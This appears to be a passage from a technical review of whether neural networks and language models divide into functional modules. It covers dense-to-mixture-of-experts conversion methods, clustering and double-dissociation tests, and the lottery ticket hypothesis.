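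### Training a new mixture to copy a layer

Boix-Adsera tested the idea on the middle feedforward layer of three small, real dense models: Pythia-70M, Gemma-3-270M and Pythia-410M. Running Wikipedia text through the earlier layers produced about 4 million training inputs for each. Boix-Adsera then trained "student" layers, some small dense layers and others MoE layers, to reproduce the original layer's outputs, a procedure known as distillation. Each student's score was the share of the variance in the original outputs that it failed to reproduce.

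MoE students did better than dense students with the same number of active neurons. In some cases on Gemma-3-270M and Pythia-410M, they matched a dense student with eight times as many active neurons. As a control, Boix-Adsera repeated the training on Gaussian inputs with the same mean and covariance as the real ones, and the MoE students had no significant advantage. The layer being copied had the same weights in both conditions, so the advantage must depend on structure in its inputs.

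Each student had 10,000 or 100,000 single-neuron experts, whereas a feedforward layer in Pythia-410M has only 4,096 neurons. The experiment therefore shows that a mixture can imitate the layer, but not whether the layer's own neurons divide into groups. The count of active neurons also excludes the router. With 100,000 experts, the router for Pythia-410M has more than 25 million weights, about three times as many as the original layer, and much of the computation that identifies what an input contains now happens there.

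Half of each MoE student's active neurons belonged to a shared expert, which is used on every input. This improved the imitation even with tens of thousands of experts available. For Pythia-70M with 256 active neurons, the unexplained variance was 3.0% without a shared expert and 2.3% when the shared expert held 128 of them.

### Regrouping a layer's own neurons

In *MoEfication*, the 2021 paper that introduced regrouping, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned T5 models for particular tasks and then split each feedforward layer into experts of 32 neurons. T5-Large, with 4,096 neurons per layer, therefore had 128 experts per layer. They grouped the neurons in two ways. One method clustered neurons with similar incoming weights. The other built a graph in which the weight of the link between neurons $i$ and $j$ is the sum of $a_i(x)\,a_j(x)$ over all inputs on which both fire, where $a_i(x)$ is the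 activation of neuron $i$, and then cut the graph into equal parts with strong internal links. For each layer, they trained a small network as the router to predict the total activation in each expert.

The converted models kept over 95% of their original performance while using 10–30% of their feedforward parameters. Zhang and colleagues took this as evidence of functional partitions, but their own comparison with random groups weakens that reading. The table shows T5-Large's average accuracy on three tests (sentiment, entailment between sentences and reading comprehension) when only 20% of the neurons run. The dense model scores 89.0%. The ideal choice picks experts by their actual activations, which removes the router's mistakes from the comparison.

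| How the neurons were grouped | Ideal choice of experts | Trained router |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 87.7% | 84.4% |
| By similar incoming weights | 88.4% | 87.4% |
| By firing together | 88.7% | 87.3% |

When the experts are chosen ideally, grouping neurons at random lowers accuracy by only 1.3 points. Better groups raise accuracy by one point in that case, and by about three when a trained router chooses the experts. Choosing the right experts matters far more. With random groups and a router that represents each expert by one randomly chosen neuron, accuracy falls to 44%. These results are good evidence that different inputs use different neurons, but only weak evidence that those neurons form groups.

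Random groups should have done worse if every active neuron mattered. If 3% of neurons fire, scattered at random over experts of 32 neurons, then about 62% of the experts contain at least one active neuron ($1-0.97^{32}$). Running only 20% of the experts must therefore skip many that contain active neurons. Test performance evidently depends on the few strongest neurons, and the selected experts can include most of those even when the neurons are grouped at random.

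Qiu, Huang and Fu (2023), in *Unlocking Emergent Modularity in Large Language Models*, used a similar split for fine-tuning. They clustered neurons by incoming weights, built the router by averaging those weights within each expert, and fine-tuned the resulting "emergent MoE" with only the chosen experts running. This raised BERT-Large's average score on a set of language tests from 84.4 to 85.1, and Llama-2-7B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 47.0 to 47.6. Grouping the neurons at random left scores slightly below those from ordinary fine-tuning, so the gain depended on how the neurons were clustered.

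What they captured is less clear. When Qiu and colleagues merged the experts back into a dense layer after fine-tuning, the gain remained. Splitting the layer only at test time produced no gain. The mixture therefore helped the model learn, but wasn't a better description of how the finished model computes. In BERT-Large, the chosen experts contained about 43% of the active neurons, so more than half were in experts the router had rejected. If the layer were made of separate blocks, nearly all the active neurons would be in the chosen experts.

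Qiu and colleagues also recorded which experts each task used. All eight tasks often used expert 33. QQP and MNLI also used expert 19 often, but MRPC and RTE rarely did. Use of expert 19 therefore didn't follow the type of task, since QQP and MRPC both ask whether two texts mean the same thing, while MNLI and RTE both ask whether one text follows from the other. The method worked only when applied sparingly. Converting every second layer in the later half of GPT2-XL slightly improved its average score, but converting every second layer throughout the model slightly lowered it.

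### Making a model sparse before converting it

T5 suits regrouping because its ReLU neurons are mostly silent. BERT uses a smoother activation function called GELU, and Zhang and colleagues first had to replace it with ReLU and continue pretraining for 400 steps. Szatkowski, Wójcik and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Activation Sparsity with Dense to Dynamic-k Mixture-of-Experts Conversion*, found that MoEfication performed poorly on larger models such as Gemma-2B. Their own method, D2DMoE, first trains the model to be sparser by penalising

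$$\frac{\left(\sum_i |a_i|\right)^2}{\sum_i a_i^2}$$

averaged over the layers, where $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$. This quantity equals 1 if a single neuron is active and $n$ if all $n$ neurons are equally active. The fine-tuning takes about a billion tokens, less than 1% of the original pretraining. D2DMoE then clusters neurons by weight and trains a router to predict the size of each expert's output. The number of experts varies from token to token, because the model runs every expert with a predicted output of at least a fraction $\tau$ of the largest.

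On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Gemma-2B converted with D2DMoE kept 99.4% of its accuracy at 80% of the original computation, compared with 92.2% for MoEfication. The D2DMoE model kept 94.3% at half the computation and 90.9% at a tenth. Since the original accuracy was only 68.4%, the model at a tenth of the computation answered 62.2% of the questions correctly, about the same as a model that always answered "yes", because about 62% of BoolQ's answers are "yes".

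D2DMoE fine-tunes the model for sparsity before converting it, which limits what it can show about ordinary dense models. For GPT-2, the sparser the model was before conversion, the better the resulting mixture performed. A GELU version converted without this fine-tuning failed badly. Where conversion succeeds, the fine-tuning may have created much of the structure that makes it possible.

If neurons fell into natural blocks of, say, 50, experts of about that size should work nearly as well as smaller ones. In GPT-2, Szatkowski, Wójcik and colleagues found that smaller experts generally gave better results, except at a size of one, where the extra computation for routing outweighed the benefit. This looks more like neurons that recombine freely than like fixed blocks, although clustering neurons by their weights might have missed the blocks.

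### Universal and specialised neurons

More recent methods work on ordinary gated models and start by separating neurons that are nearly always active from the rest. *Analytical FFN-to-MoE Restructuring via Activation Pattern Analysis* (Pei, Zhen and colleagues, 2025) measured how often each neuron in a layer of Llama-2-7B ranked among the 1,000 most active. Most neurons did so on few tokens, with the distribution peaking near 7% of tokens, while a small group did so on nearly all tokens. The paper's method, CMoE, puts the most frequently active neurons into a shared expert and clusters the others by which tokens activate them.

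The small group seems to be a stable feature of the model. Pei and colleagues chose the shared neurons separately on mathematics, science and code, and any two of the three selections overlapped by 80–86%. The layer has 11,008 neurons, so at most 9% of them could be in the top 1,000 on every token. CMoE's default shared expert contains three-eighths of all neurons, so most of its neurons are not universal in this sense. The conversion keeps them running because the model does better with them.

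The remaining neurons are not rarely used specialists either. A neuron that ranks in the top 1,000 on 7% of tokens does so about once every 14 tokens, and the average over all neurons must be 9% by construction. Pei and colleagues describe these neurons as active only for specific inputs, but neurons in a layer without groups would also have rates this close to the average.

*ExpertWeaver* draws the line between universal and specialised neurons differently. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertWeaver*, start with five examples from each of more than 40 language tasks. For every neuron they compute the gate value, $\mathrm{Swish}(w_i\cdot x)$, averaged over the tokens of each example. The list of these averages is the neuron's activation profile. They then take the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of the neuron's activation strength across tasks and compute its coefficient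 of variation,

$$\mathrm{CV}_i=\frac{\sigma_i}{\mu_i+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A neuron with average strengths of 1.0, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.0 on four tasks has a CV of 0.07 and counts as universal. One with strengths of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 1.7 has a CV of 1.39 and counts as specialised, since the threshold is 0.6. The first and last layers of the model turned out to consist mostly of universal neurons, and the middle layers contained many specialised ones. Related tasks also activated similar sets of specialised neurons.

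The next step sets the size of the shared expert. If $r$ is the share of specialised neurons in a layer, the shared expert receives a share

$$\alpha=0.7-0.5\,r$$

of the layer's neurons. Even a layer in which every neuron counted as specialised would keep 20% of them always on. Zhao and colleagues fill the shared expert with the neurons that have the highest average activation, not those with the lowest CV, so a strong but variable neuron can end up there. They chose the threshold and the limits of 20% and 70% because these gave the best MMLU scores.

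An algorithm called balanced k-means then sorts the other neurons into experts of equal size, placing neurons with similar profiles together. In Qwen2.5-7B there are 64 experts per layer, counting those that form the shared part, with 296 neurons each. Finally, the router's vector for each expert is the centroid, or average, of its neurons' gate weights:

$$r_e=\frac{1}{|C_e|}\sum_{i\in C_e}w_i$$

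where $C_e$ is the set of neurons in expert $e$. The experts with the largest $r_e\cdot x$ run, and the layer adds their outputs to that of the shared expert. None of this requires training.

### What choosing neurons in groups costs

Zhao and colleagues compared ExpertWeaver with other ways of leaving neurons out. One chooses neurons individually for each token by the size of their gate values. Two others, LLM-Pruner and FLAP, are static pruning methods, which delete the same parts for every input. The table gives each method's average accuracy on five sets of test questions. None of the methods included retraining.

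| What the model leaves out | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (dense) | 72.8% | 75.2% |
| Half the neurons, chosen individually for each token | 68.2% | 72.9% |
| A quarter, in groups chosen for each token (ExpertWeaver) | 60.4% | 67.0% |
| A quarter, in groups chosen for each token (CMoE) | 57.2% | – |
| A quarter, deleted for good (LLM-Pruner) | 48.2% | 65.0% |
| A quarter, deleted for good (FLAP) | 45.8% | 58.7% |

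ExpertWeaver beats static pruning on both models, as expected if different inputs need different neurons, though it leads LLM-Pruner by only two points on Qwen2.5-7B. Comparing it with methods that choose neurons individually weakens the mixture claim more. Skipping half the neurons of Qwen2.5-7B individually lowers the score by 2.3 points, while skipping a quarter of them in groups lowers it by 8.2. For Llama-3-8B the drops are 4.6 and 12.4 points. If neurons switched on and off together in blocks, choosing whole blocks would lower the score only slightly more than choosing single neurons.

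Part of the gap comes from the router. Choosing neurons individually uses each neuron's actual gate value, while ExpertWeaver estimates from an average over 296 neurons. In T5-Large, replacing the trained router with an ideal choice of experts recovered between one and three points. No comparable test exists for ExpertWeaver, so its 8.2 points are an upper limit on the loss from grouping in this comparison.

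CMoE's results support the same conclusion. Pei and colleagues report perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the loss. For Llama-2-7B on Wikipedia text, perplexity was 5.27 in the dense model and 5.25 when the converted model skipped an eighth of its neurons. It rose to 5.78 at a quarter, 7.71 at a half and 12.73 at three-quarters. Loss was therefore 5.6% higher than in the dense model when a quarter were skipped and 23% higher when half were, even though only the converted model had been lightly fine-tuned on the same kind of text. In inneratom-ai's tests, by contrast, the experimenter removed the weakest neurons individually from dense Gemma 3 models, and loss rose by 2.9% with more than 60% of them gone. The gap between the two sets of results is large, although the models differ.

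Better ways of forming groups narrow the gap. *DOT-MoE* (2026) learns the grouping and the router together by gradient descent, evaluating each split by its effect on the layer's output. In a test on single layers of Llama-2, the error in the reconstructed output was more than twice as high with CMoE's groups as with DOT-MoE's, and more than 35 times as high with those of LLaMA-MoE, which splits neurons at random. Clustering neurons by when they fire ignores the direction of their outgoing weights, so neurons that always fire together may still contribute very different things to the output.

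*Spectral-MoE* (Broveak, Kubicka and Tambe, 2026) also lets the number of active experts vary between layers and tokens within a fixed total. The next table gives average accuracy on six tests when about a quarter of the feedforward neurons run.

| Method | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model | 76.6% | 79.4% | 80.6% |
| LLaMA-MoE | 34.9% | 34.9% | – |
| CMoE | 51.7% | 50.1% | – |
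| DOT-MoE | 61.5% | 59.8% | 63.3% |
| Spectral-MoE | 62.8% | 62.3% | 63.3% |

Guessing would score about 37% on these tests, so the randomly split model does little or no better than chance. The best method keeps roughly 60–65% of the dense models' margin over guessing. It is the cleanest test of regrouping so far, because it freezes the original weights and keeps only one expert per layer always on (128 of 11,008 neurons in Llama-2-7B). The loss of 14 to 17 points isn't all due to grouping, because models of this size lose accuracy at this sparsity even when the experimenter picks neurons individually.

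Random grouping barely hurt T5's performance but ruined Llama's. Pei and colleagues offer a likely reason. If a random split scatters the always-active neurons over all the experts, the router can't safely skip any of them. Some of the advantage of modern grouping methods may therefore come from collecting those neurons in one place rather than from finding specialist groups among the others. Their comparison doesn't separate these two effects, because CMoE both changed MoEfication's clustering and added a shared expert. With the same router and a quarter of the neurons skipped, Llama-2-7B scored 37.3% on MMLU with MoEfication's weight clusters and 44.0% with CMoE's groups.

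Retraining can recover more. Zhao and colleagues also converted Qwen2.5-7B into a mixture that runs 16 of its 64 experts and trained it on another 200 billion tokens. The mixture then averaged 63.5% on eight tests, against 72.5% for the dense model. But after that much retraining, the experts are largely a product of the new data and training, so their performance is weak evidence of how the dense model was organised.

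### How often the experts run

None of these conversions produces rarely used experts, partly because of how they work. When ExpertWeaver skips a quarter of the neurons, 48 of the 64 experts run on each token. In a layer where half the neurons count as specialised, the shared expert accounts for 29 of those 48. The other 19 are chosen from the remaining 35, so the average routed expert runs on 54% of tokens. In CMoE's default version the figure is 60%. Usage varied more across MoEfication's experts, and the inputs that used its least popular experts (those chosen on under 10% of inputs) resembled one another more than they resembled other inputs.

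The calibration data are also too small to reveal rare groups. CMoE clusters neurons using about 16,000 tokens and records only the ten most active neurons on each, so the average neuron appears about 15 times and many must appear less often. ExpertWeaver uses a few hundred examples. Neurons that are inactive on all of them have nearly identical profiles, so a clustering algorithm will tend to put them in the same expert. That expert would then look like a single rare specialist even if its neurons respond to unrelated inputs.

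## Whether neurons form separate groups

Converting a dense layer into a mixture puts its neurons into groups, even if the layer had none before. More direct tests look for clusters in the weights, or find the parts that each task needs and check how separate those parts are.

### Clusters in the weights

Filan, Hod and colleagues (2020), in *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular*, treated a network as a graph. Each neuron is a node, and the size of the weight between two neurons, ignoring its sign, is the strength of their link. They divided the neurons into groups $X_1,\dots,X_k$ and computed the normalised cut, or n-cut:

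$$\text{n-cut}(X_1,\dots,X_k)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\bar X_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}$$

Here $W(X_i,\bar X_i)$ is the total strength of the links between group $i$ and the rest of the network. The volume, $\mathrm{vol}(X_i)$, is the sum of the link strengths of every neuron in the group, so a link between two members counts twice. A low n-cut means that strong links mostly connect neurons in the same group.

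Suppose neurons $a_1$ and $a_2$ feed into $b_1$ and $b_2$. The links $a_1b_1$ and $a_2b_2$ have strength 4, and the two crossing links have strength 1. With the groups $\{a_1,b_1\}$ and $\{a_2,b_2\}$, the links between the groups have total strength 2 and each group has a volume of 10, so the n-cut is $2/10+2/10=0.4$. If the same four weights are rearranged so that both of $a_1$'s links have strength 4 and both of $a_2$'s have strength 1, the same groups give an n-cut of $5/13+5/7\approx1.1$, and no other division into two groups does better.

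Rearrangements like this one can serve as a random baseline for measuring clustering. In the follow-up paper, *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), the researchers divided each network into 12 groups and compared its n-cut with those of 50 copies in which they had randomly shuffled each layer's weights. Each copy has the same weights as the trained network, so if the trained network has a lower n-cut, training must have arranged the weights into clusters and not merely made some of them large. In the 2020 paper, the researchers reported that pruned networks, from which they had deleted many of the weights, were surprisingly modular.

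These were simple feedforward and convolutional networks. Transformers are harder to treat this way because no single weight connects neurons in different layers. The strength of their direct link is a virtual weight, the dot product $w_j\cdot u_i$ of the later neuron's incoming weights and the earlier neuron's outgoing weights. With far more neurons than dimensions, most of these products cannot be zero, even for unrelated neurons.

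Turner and colleagues showed that virtual weights can be misleading. They rewrote a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters as about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs. The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" to the outputs favours "utions" as the next token, but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. This weight affects the model's predictions about a thousandth as much as the most effective weights from "IN" do, and its small effect is harmful. Turner and colleagues call such weights interference weights and attribute them to superposition. Anthropic's researchers had already found many virtual weights in a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, between features that were never active together in millions of tokens.

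A clustering algorithm that uses only the weights would count these links as real connections. Two groups of neurons that never work together could look tightly connected, so a transformer could fail the clusterability test even if it behaves as a mixture when it runs. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, say they traced how a model handles one prompt at a time mainly to avoid this problem.

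But interference doesn't explain all the density. Turner and colleagues found that deleting the 70% of virtual weights with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only about 0.01. But in a random sample, 47.6% of the virtual weights improved the model's predictions on average. Even this tiny model therefore has tens of millions of useful links, at least when described in terms of tokens and features.

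### Masks for subtasks

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, objected that clusters of connections need not correspond to any function. They looked instead for the weights that a particular subtask needs. After training a network on a whole task, they froze its weights and gave each weight $i$ a number $l_i$, which sets the probability $1/(1+e^{-l_i})$ of keeping that weight. They then adjusted these numbers to minimise

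$$L_{\mathrm{subtask}}+\alpha\sum_i l_i$$

where $L_{\mathrm{subtask}}$ is the error on the subtask alone. The second term pushes every weight out of the mask unless the subtask needs it. The final mask keeps the weights whose probability is above one half.

Inverting a mask deletes exactly the weights it selected. This allows a *double-dissociation* test of whether removing group A harms task A but not task B, and removing group B harms task B but not task A. The test needs both directions because, if task A is more fragile, removing almost anything will harm A and spare B.

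Csordás and colleagues ran the test on a feedforward network and an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes its input in steps. Both networks compute two separate sums, $a+b$ and $c+d$, each modulo 100. Guessing would be right 1% of the time.

| Weights removed | Feedforward: first sum | Feedforward: second sum | LSTM: first sum | LSTM: second sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those needed for the first sum | 20% | 94% | 2% | 100% |
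| Those needed for the second sum | 92% | 21% | 99% | 2% |

Both networks pass, the LSTM almost perfectly. But each network learned addition twice, once for each pair of inputs, so its two groups of weights do the same job. In another experiment, a network had to either add or multiply two numbers, using the same input and output units for both operations. The two operations shared more weights in the first and last layers than in the layers between. Csordás and colleagues conclude that weight sharing between operations depends more on which input and output units they use than on how similar they are. A network can therefore contain separate groups of weights that perform the same function on different inputs.

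Csordás and colleagues also applied this method to image classifiers. They trained a mask on nine of the ten classes in a set of small photographs, leaving the final layer's mask unchanged. Accuracy on the missing class fell sharply, so the network had weights that only this class needed. Without the weights for aeroplanes, the network tended to label them as birds or ships, which also appear against blue backgrounds. Accuracy on the other nine classes hardly fell, but this is less informative because the mask was trained to preserve them.

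Some groups of weights served only part of a task. In SCAN, a network translates artificial commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of moves. Csordás and colleagues took an LSTM that had learned all kinds of commands and trained a mask on a sample in which "jump" appeared only by itself. The mask removed almost half of the output weights for jumping, and the masked network then did badly on commands that combined "jump" with other words. The network had evidently learned particular combinations separately, even though one rule covers them all. These weights would therefore have seemed dispensable if their use had been measured only on a sample without those combinations.

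A mask that performs well is not sufficient evidence of a module, because selecting weights is itself a form of training. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) notes that masks can find well-performing subnetworks even in networks with random weights, although masks performed substantially better on trained networks in its own experiments. The damage from inverting a mask is stronger evidence, because the mask is not trained to preserve performance on the other task.

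### Functional experts in T5

In *Emergent Modularity*, Zhang and colleagues tested whether transformer neurons with the same speciality fall into the same groups. They used MoEfication to divide each feedforward layer of T5 into 16 groups, or experts, without changing the model. For each of 576 yes-or-no questions, they picked the 1% of neurons in a layer whose activity best predicted the answer. They called an expert functional if it contained more of these neurons than expected by chance, at a significance threshold of 0.001.

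The table also gives a concentration score, which is the density of these neurons in functional experts relative to an even spread.

| What the questions test | Functional experts among random groups | Functional experts among MoEfication groups | Concentration in MoEfication groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word senses | 25.2% | 33.8% | 2.0 |
| Facts | 6.1% | 21.4% | 2.7 |
| Language tasks, such as judging sentiment | 0.7% | 12.0% | 3.3 |

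A quarter of the random groups pass the test for word senses because the same neurons often predict the answers to many such questions. The significance test assumes that the questions are independent, so it is more informative to compare the MoEfication groups with the random groups. That comparison is evidence of real grouping, most clearly for language tasks. But if the relevant neurons were spread evenly, each expert would contain one-sixteenth of them. A concentration of 3.3 times that share means that a functional expert contains only about 20% of the neurons for its function.

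Zhang and colleagues also added noise to the experts that best predicted the answers on four language tasks. Disturbing 10% of the experts in the last four layers, about 3% of all experts, reduced average accuracy to roughly the level of guessing. Once the disturbed share exceeded 6%, this did more damage than adding noise to the same number of neurons chosen individually as the best predictors. Neurons in the same expert therefore seem to depend on one another. The damage extended to five tasks not used to choose the experts, which suggests that these experts serve language tasks in general. The experiment doesn't show that a different ability survives, which a double dissociation would require.

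The groups appear early in training. Zhang and colleagues trained T5 from scratch and ranked the groups, or experts, at each checkpoint by how well they predicted the answers. After about 15% of training, the rankings at consecutive checkpoints had a correlation of 0.9. Single neurons took until about 75% of training to become equally stable. Averaging over many neurons reduces fluctuation, but it doesn't fully explain this difference, because random groups of the same size also stabilised later than the experts. Zhang and colleagues infer that training first fixes each group's function and then refines its neurons. However, they defined the groups using the finished model, so the comparison may favour groups that lasted.

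### Double dissociation in large language models

Han, Andreas and colleagues ran by far the largest double-dissociation test in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (August 2026). They tested six dense models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks from four domains (language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning), each of which relies on a different network in the human brain.

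For each task, Han and colleagues wrote pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". They scored every feedforward neuron by

$$(z_i^{\mathrm{original}}-z_i^{\mathrm{alternative}})\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i}$$

where $z_i$ is the neuron's activation and $m$ measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the alternative one. The score estimates how much the answer would change if the neuron behaved as it does on the other problem. They kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task. The overlap between two tasks' sets, meaning the neurons in both sets divided by the neurons in either, averaged 12.9% within a domain and 3.0% across domains.

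To test what these neurons do, Han and colleagues took the top neurons for one task, replaced their activations with those from the alternative problem, and measured the model's accuracy on a different task. The table shows the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Domain of the neurons changed | Loss on other tasks in that domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | under 0.5 |
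| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

All four domains passed in both directions, and the pattern was similar in all six models. Shared vocabulary doesn't seem to fully explain this, because GPT-2, which represents the meanings of words but can't solve the reasoning problems, separated language from the three kinds of reasoning but did not separate those three from one another.

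This is strong evidence of specialisation, but the paired design makes separate groups easier to find. A neuron that does the same thing on both problems gets a score of zero, even if it is essential to solving them. The method therefore excludes most of the neurons that different tasks could share, such as those that process the question. For example, Han and colleagues suggest that the language neurons prepare the input for the reasoning systems, yet disrupting those neurons hardly affected reasoning. Most of the language tasks test a grammatical choice, such as a singular or plural ending, so the selected neurons may control such choices without being essential for understanding the text.

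The groups also aren't completely separate. Two random sets, each containing 0.1% of the neurons, would overlap by about 0.05%, so the 3.0% overlap across domains is about 60 times what chance would produce. The groups aren't rarely used either, since almost every sentence requires grammar, and domains as broad as social reasoning come up constantly in ordinary text.

### Shared layers, separate neurons

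Studies differ on how much the circuits for different tasks overlap, partly because they divide the network into parts of different sizes. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared two sizes on six tasks and five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The larger parts were attention heads (the separate units of an attention layer) and whole feedforward layers, and the smaller parts were single neurons. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they selected the 10% of parts with the highest estimated effect on the answer. The task's circuit consisted of the parts selected in at least half of the examples.

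Circuits made of heads and whole layers were nearly interchangeable. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than removing another task's circuit. For circuits made of neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. A second method of estimating effects gave differences of 5.4 and 26.8 points, respectively. The two results are compatible because tasks can use the same layer but different neurons within it. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 parts common to all six circuits were whole feedforward layers.

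The neuron circuits pass the double-dissociation test but do poorly on grouping. In the median case, only 3.9% of the neurons in one example's circuit belonged to the task's circuit. If each task had its own block of neurons, as in the block layer with 1,000 neurons, the figure would be near 100%. Some variation is expected because examples of the same task have different answers and words. Still, the result looks more like a small core of neurons that recur across a task, plus a much larger set that changes with each example. Han and colleagues' sets are consistent with this because they contain the neurons that matter most over a whole task, which needn't all matter on any one problem.

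Li and Subramani repeated the test on Gemma-2-2B using features from sparse autoencoders instead of neurons, and still didn't find separate groups. The feature circuits were about as specific to their tasks as the neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

Most evidence for reuse comes from attention heads. Li and Subramani cite earlier work on GPT-2 Medium in which two tasks, identifying who receives something in a sentence about two people and naming the colour of an object, shared 78% of the heads in their circuits. Heads can also be specific to a kind of task. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports that, on average, 73% of a task's "lexical task heads" were the same across two styles of prompt, but unrelated tasks often used different ones.

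Two tasks that use the same attention head may not share a computation. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two things that may change when a head serves a new task: the facts it responds to and how its output affects later parts of the model. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reviews several such studies and concludes that researchers should assume neither reuse nor its absence in a new setting.

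Conversely, circuits that do similar work may use different parts of the network. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, compared tasks about the form of language, such as grammar, with tasks that use language to reason or recall facts. The circuits for the formal tasks did not overlap especially strongly with one another, which counts against a single language region. The researchers found some separation between the two kinds of task only when they tested how well the circuit for one task could perform another.

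### When the network compensates

Ablation can miss a group's role when another group does the same work, just as it can with single neurons. Suppose two groups each add 3 points to the score of the right answer, and a wrong answer has a score of 2. Removing either group leaves the right answer ahead by 3 to 2, so accuracy doesn't change. Removing both drops the right answer's score to 0, and the model chooses the wrong answer. Later layers may also hide a group's role by contributing more when its signal is missing.

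Li and Subramani may have observed a case of this. When they ablated the neuron circuit for the task about two people, accuracy on that task did not change. The rest of the network may have compensated, or the circuit may have lacked the important neurons, which is possible when so few neurons recur across examples. Removing groups in combination, or removing progressively more neurons, would help distinguish these explanations.

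Retraining gives a network more room to compensate for disabled parts. Zhang and colleagues blocked the functional experts for each task in the last four layers of Switch Transformer, a model built from experts, and then fine-tuned it. It averaged 72.8% on seven tasks, compared with 73.2% for the unrestricted model. Other parts of the network could evidently be trained to replace the blocked experts.

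This affects both halves of a double dissociation. A group may fail the test because another group takes over its function. Two tasks that share neurons may also appear separate because one of them has a backup when the experimenter removes those neurons. The small losses across domains in Han and colleagues' experiment therefore put no firm limit on how much the domains share.

### Deciding where a group ends

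Each of these tests requires deciding what belongs to a group. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, a LessWrong essay from November, argues that this decision is the central difficulty. The essay starts from the idea that training selects circuits somewhat as evolution selects organisms, and finds that the predictions change greatly with the exact definition of a circuit. It proposes starting from the intuition that the parts of a circuit "live together, die together", and then asking how to find parts that training selects together.

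That standard might not pick out the same groups as the tests above. Neurons can work together on many inputs and still change independently during training. The two adders that Csordás and colleagues found do the same job, but training could damage one and leave the other intact, so this standard would count them as two groups, while grouping by function would count them as one.

The choice of measurement also makes a large difference in practice. Li and Subramani estimated effects with two methods, and the circuits the two methods found for the same task overlapped by only 16% when the parts were neurons and 23% when they were heads and whole layers. For heads and whole layers, one of the methods found circuits for two different tasks that overlapped by 56%, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did.

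## Lottery tickets and masks for single tasks

Csordás and colleagues used masks to check whether subtasks rely on separate weights. Other researchers use masks to look for a small part of a network that can perform a task by itself. The best-known work of this kind is on the lottery ticket hypothesis, and later studies of specialist subnetworks in language models build on it.

### The hypothesis and the pruning procedure

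By 2018, researchers could prune more than 90% of a trained network's weights without harming its accuracy, but networks that started out that sparse usually learned less well. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) found exceptions, which they called winning tickets. They hypothesized that a dense network with random starting weights contains a much smaller subnetwork that can learn the task as well as the whole network, and at least as fast, if it is trained alone from its original starting weights.

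More formally, let $\theta_0$ be the starting weights, $m$ a mask with a 0 or a 1 for each weight, and $\odot$ multiplication entry by entry. Suppose the dense network reaches its lowest loss on held-back data after $j$ training steps, with test accuracy $a$. The hypothesis is that for some mask, a network that starts from $m\odot\theta_0$ reaches its own lowest loss after $j'$ steps with accuracy $a'$, where

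$$j'\le j,\qquad a'\ge a,\qquad \|m\|_0\ll|\theta|$$

Here $\|m\|_0$ is the number of weights the mask keeps and $|\theta|$ is the total number. Frankle and Carbin searched for such masks by iterative magnitude pruning:

1. Give the network random weights $\theta_0$ and train it.
2. Delete the smallest surviving weights, for example 20% of those in each layer.
3. Reset the others to their values in $\theta_0$.
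4. Train this smaller network, then return to step 2.

After $n$ rounds about $0.8^n$ of the weights remain, which is 21% after seven rounds and less than 4% after fifteen.

Their main example was a network with 266,000 weights that classifies handwritten digits. A ticket with 21% of the weights reached its lowest loss 38% sooner than the full network. Accuracy peaked at 13.5% of the weights, slightly above that of the full network, and a ticket with 3.6% of the weights (about 9,600) still matched the full network. In small convolutional networks that classify colour photographs, tickets learned up to 3.5 times as fast and gained up to 3.5 percentage points in accuracy.

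The starting weights mattered as well as the mask. When Frankle and Carbin kept the digit network's masks but drew new random weights, accuracy fell below the original network's once only 21% of the weights remained. With the original starting weights, this didn't happen until 2.9% remained. In two deeper networks, the procedure found no tickets at the usual learning rate. Starting training at a lower rate and raising it gradually solved this in only one of them. All these networks were image classifiers, and the largest had 20 million weights.

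### One subnetwork for every input

A winning ticket doesn't meet the condition of conditional use, because its mask $m$ doesn't depend on the input $x$. The same 9,600 weights process both a 3 and an 8. Baykal and colleagues call this static sparsity.

A ticket also doesn't show how the trained dense network works, because the ticket is trained separately after the reset and its final weights can differ from those of the same connections in the dense network. Frankle and Carbin conjecture that ordinary training finds and trains a well-initialised subnetwork, but they didn't test this. Even if they are right, the dense network would contain one subnetwork that does the whole task, plus many weights that do little, rather than a collection of specialists.

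*The Propensity for Density in Feed-Forward Models* (Schoots, Jackson and colleagues, 2024) tests the related idea that a task needs a core of fixed size, however large the network is. The researchers trained networks of different widths and deleted the smallest weights, without retraining, until accuracy fell by 5%. At its default width, the digit network kept 43% of its weights, or about 115,000. A version five times as wide, with about seven times as many weights, kept 32%, or about 622,000, which is more than the total in a network of twice the default width. A core of fixed size would have been only 6% of the wider network's weights.

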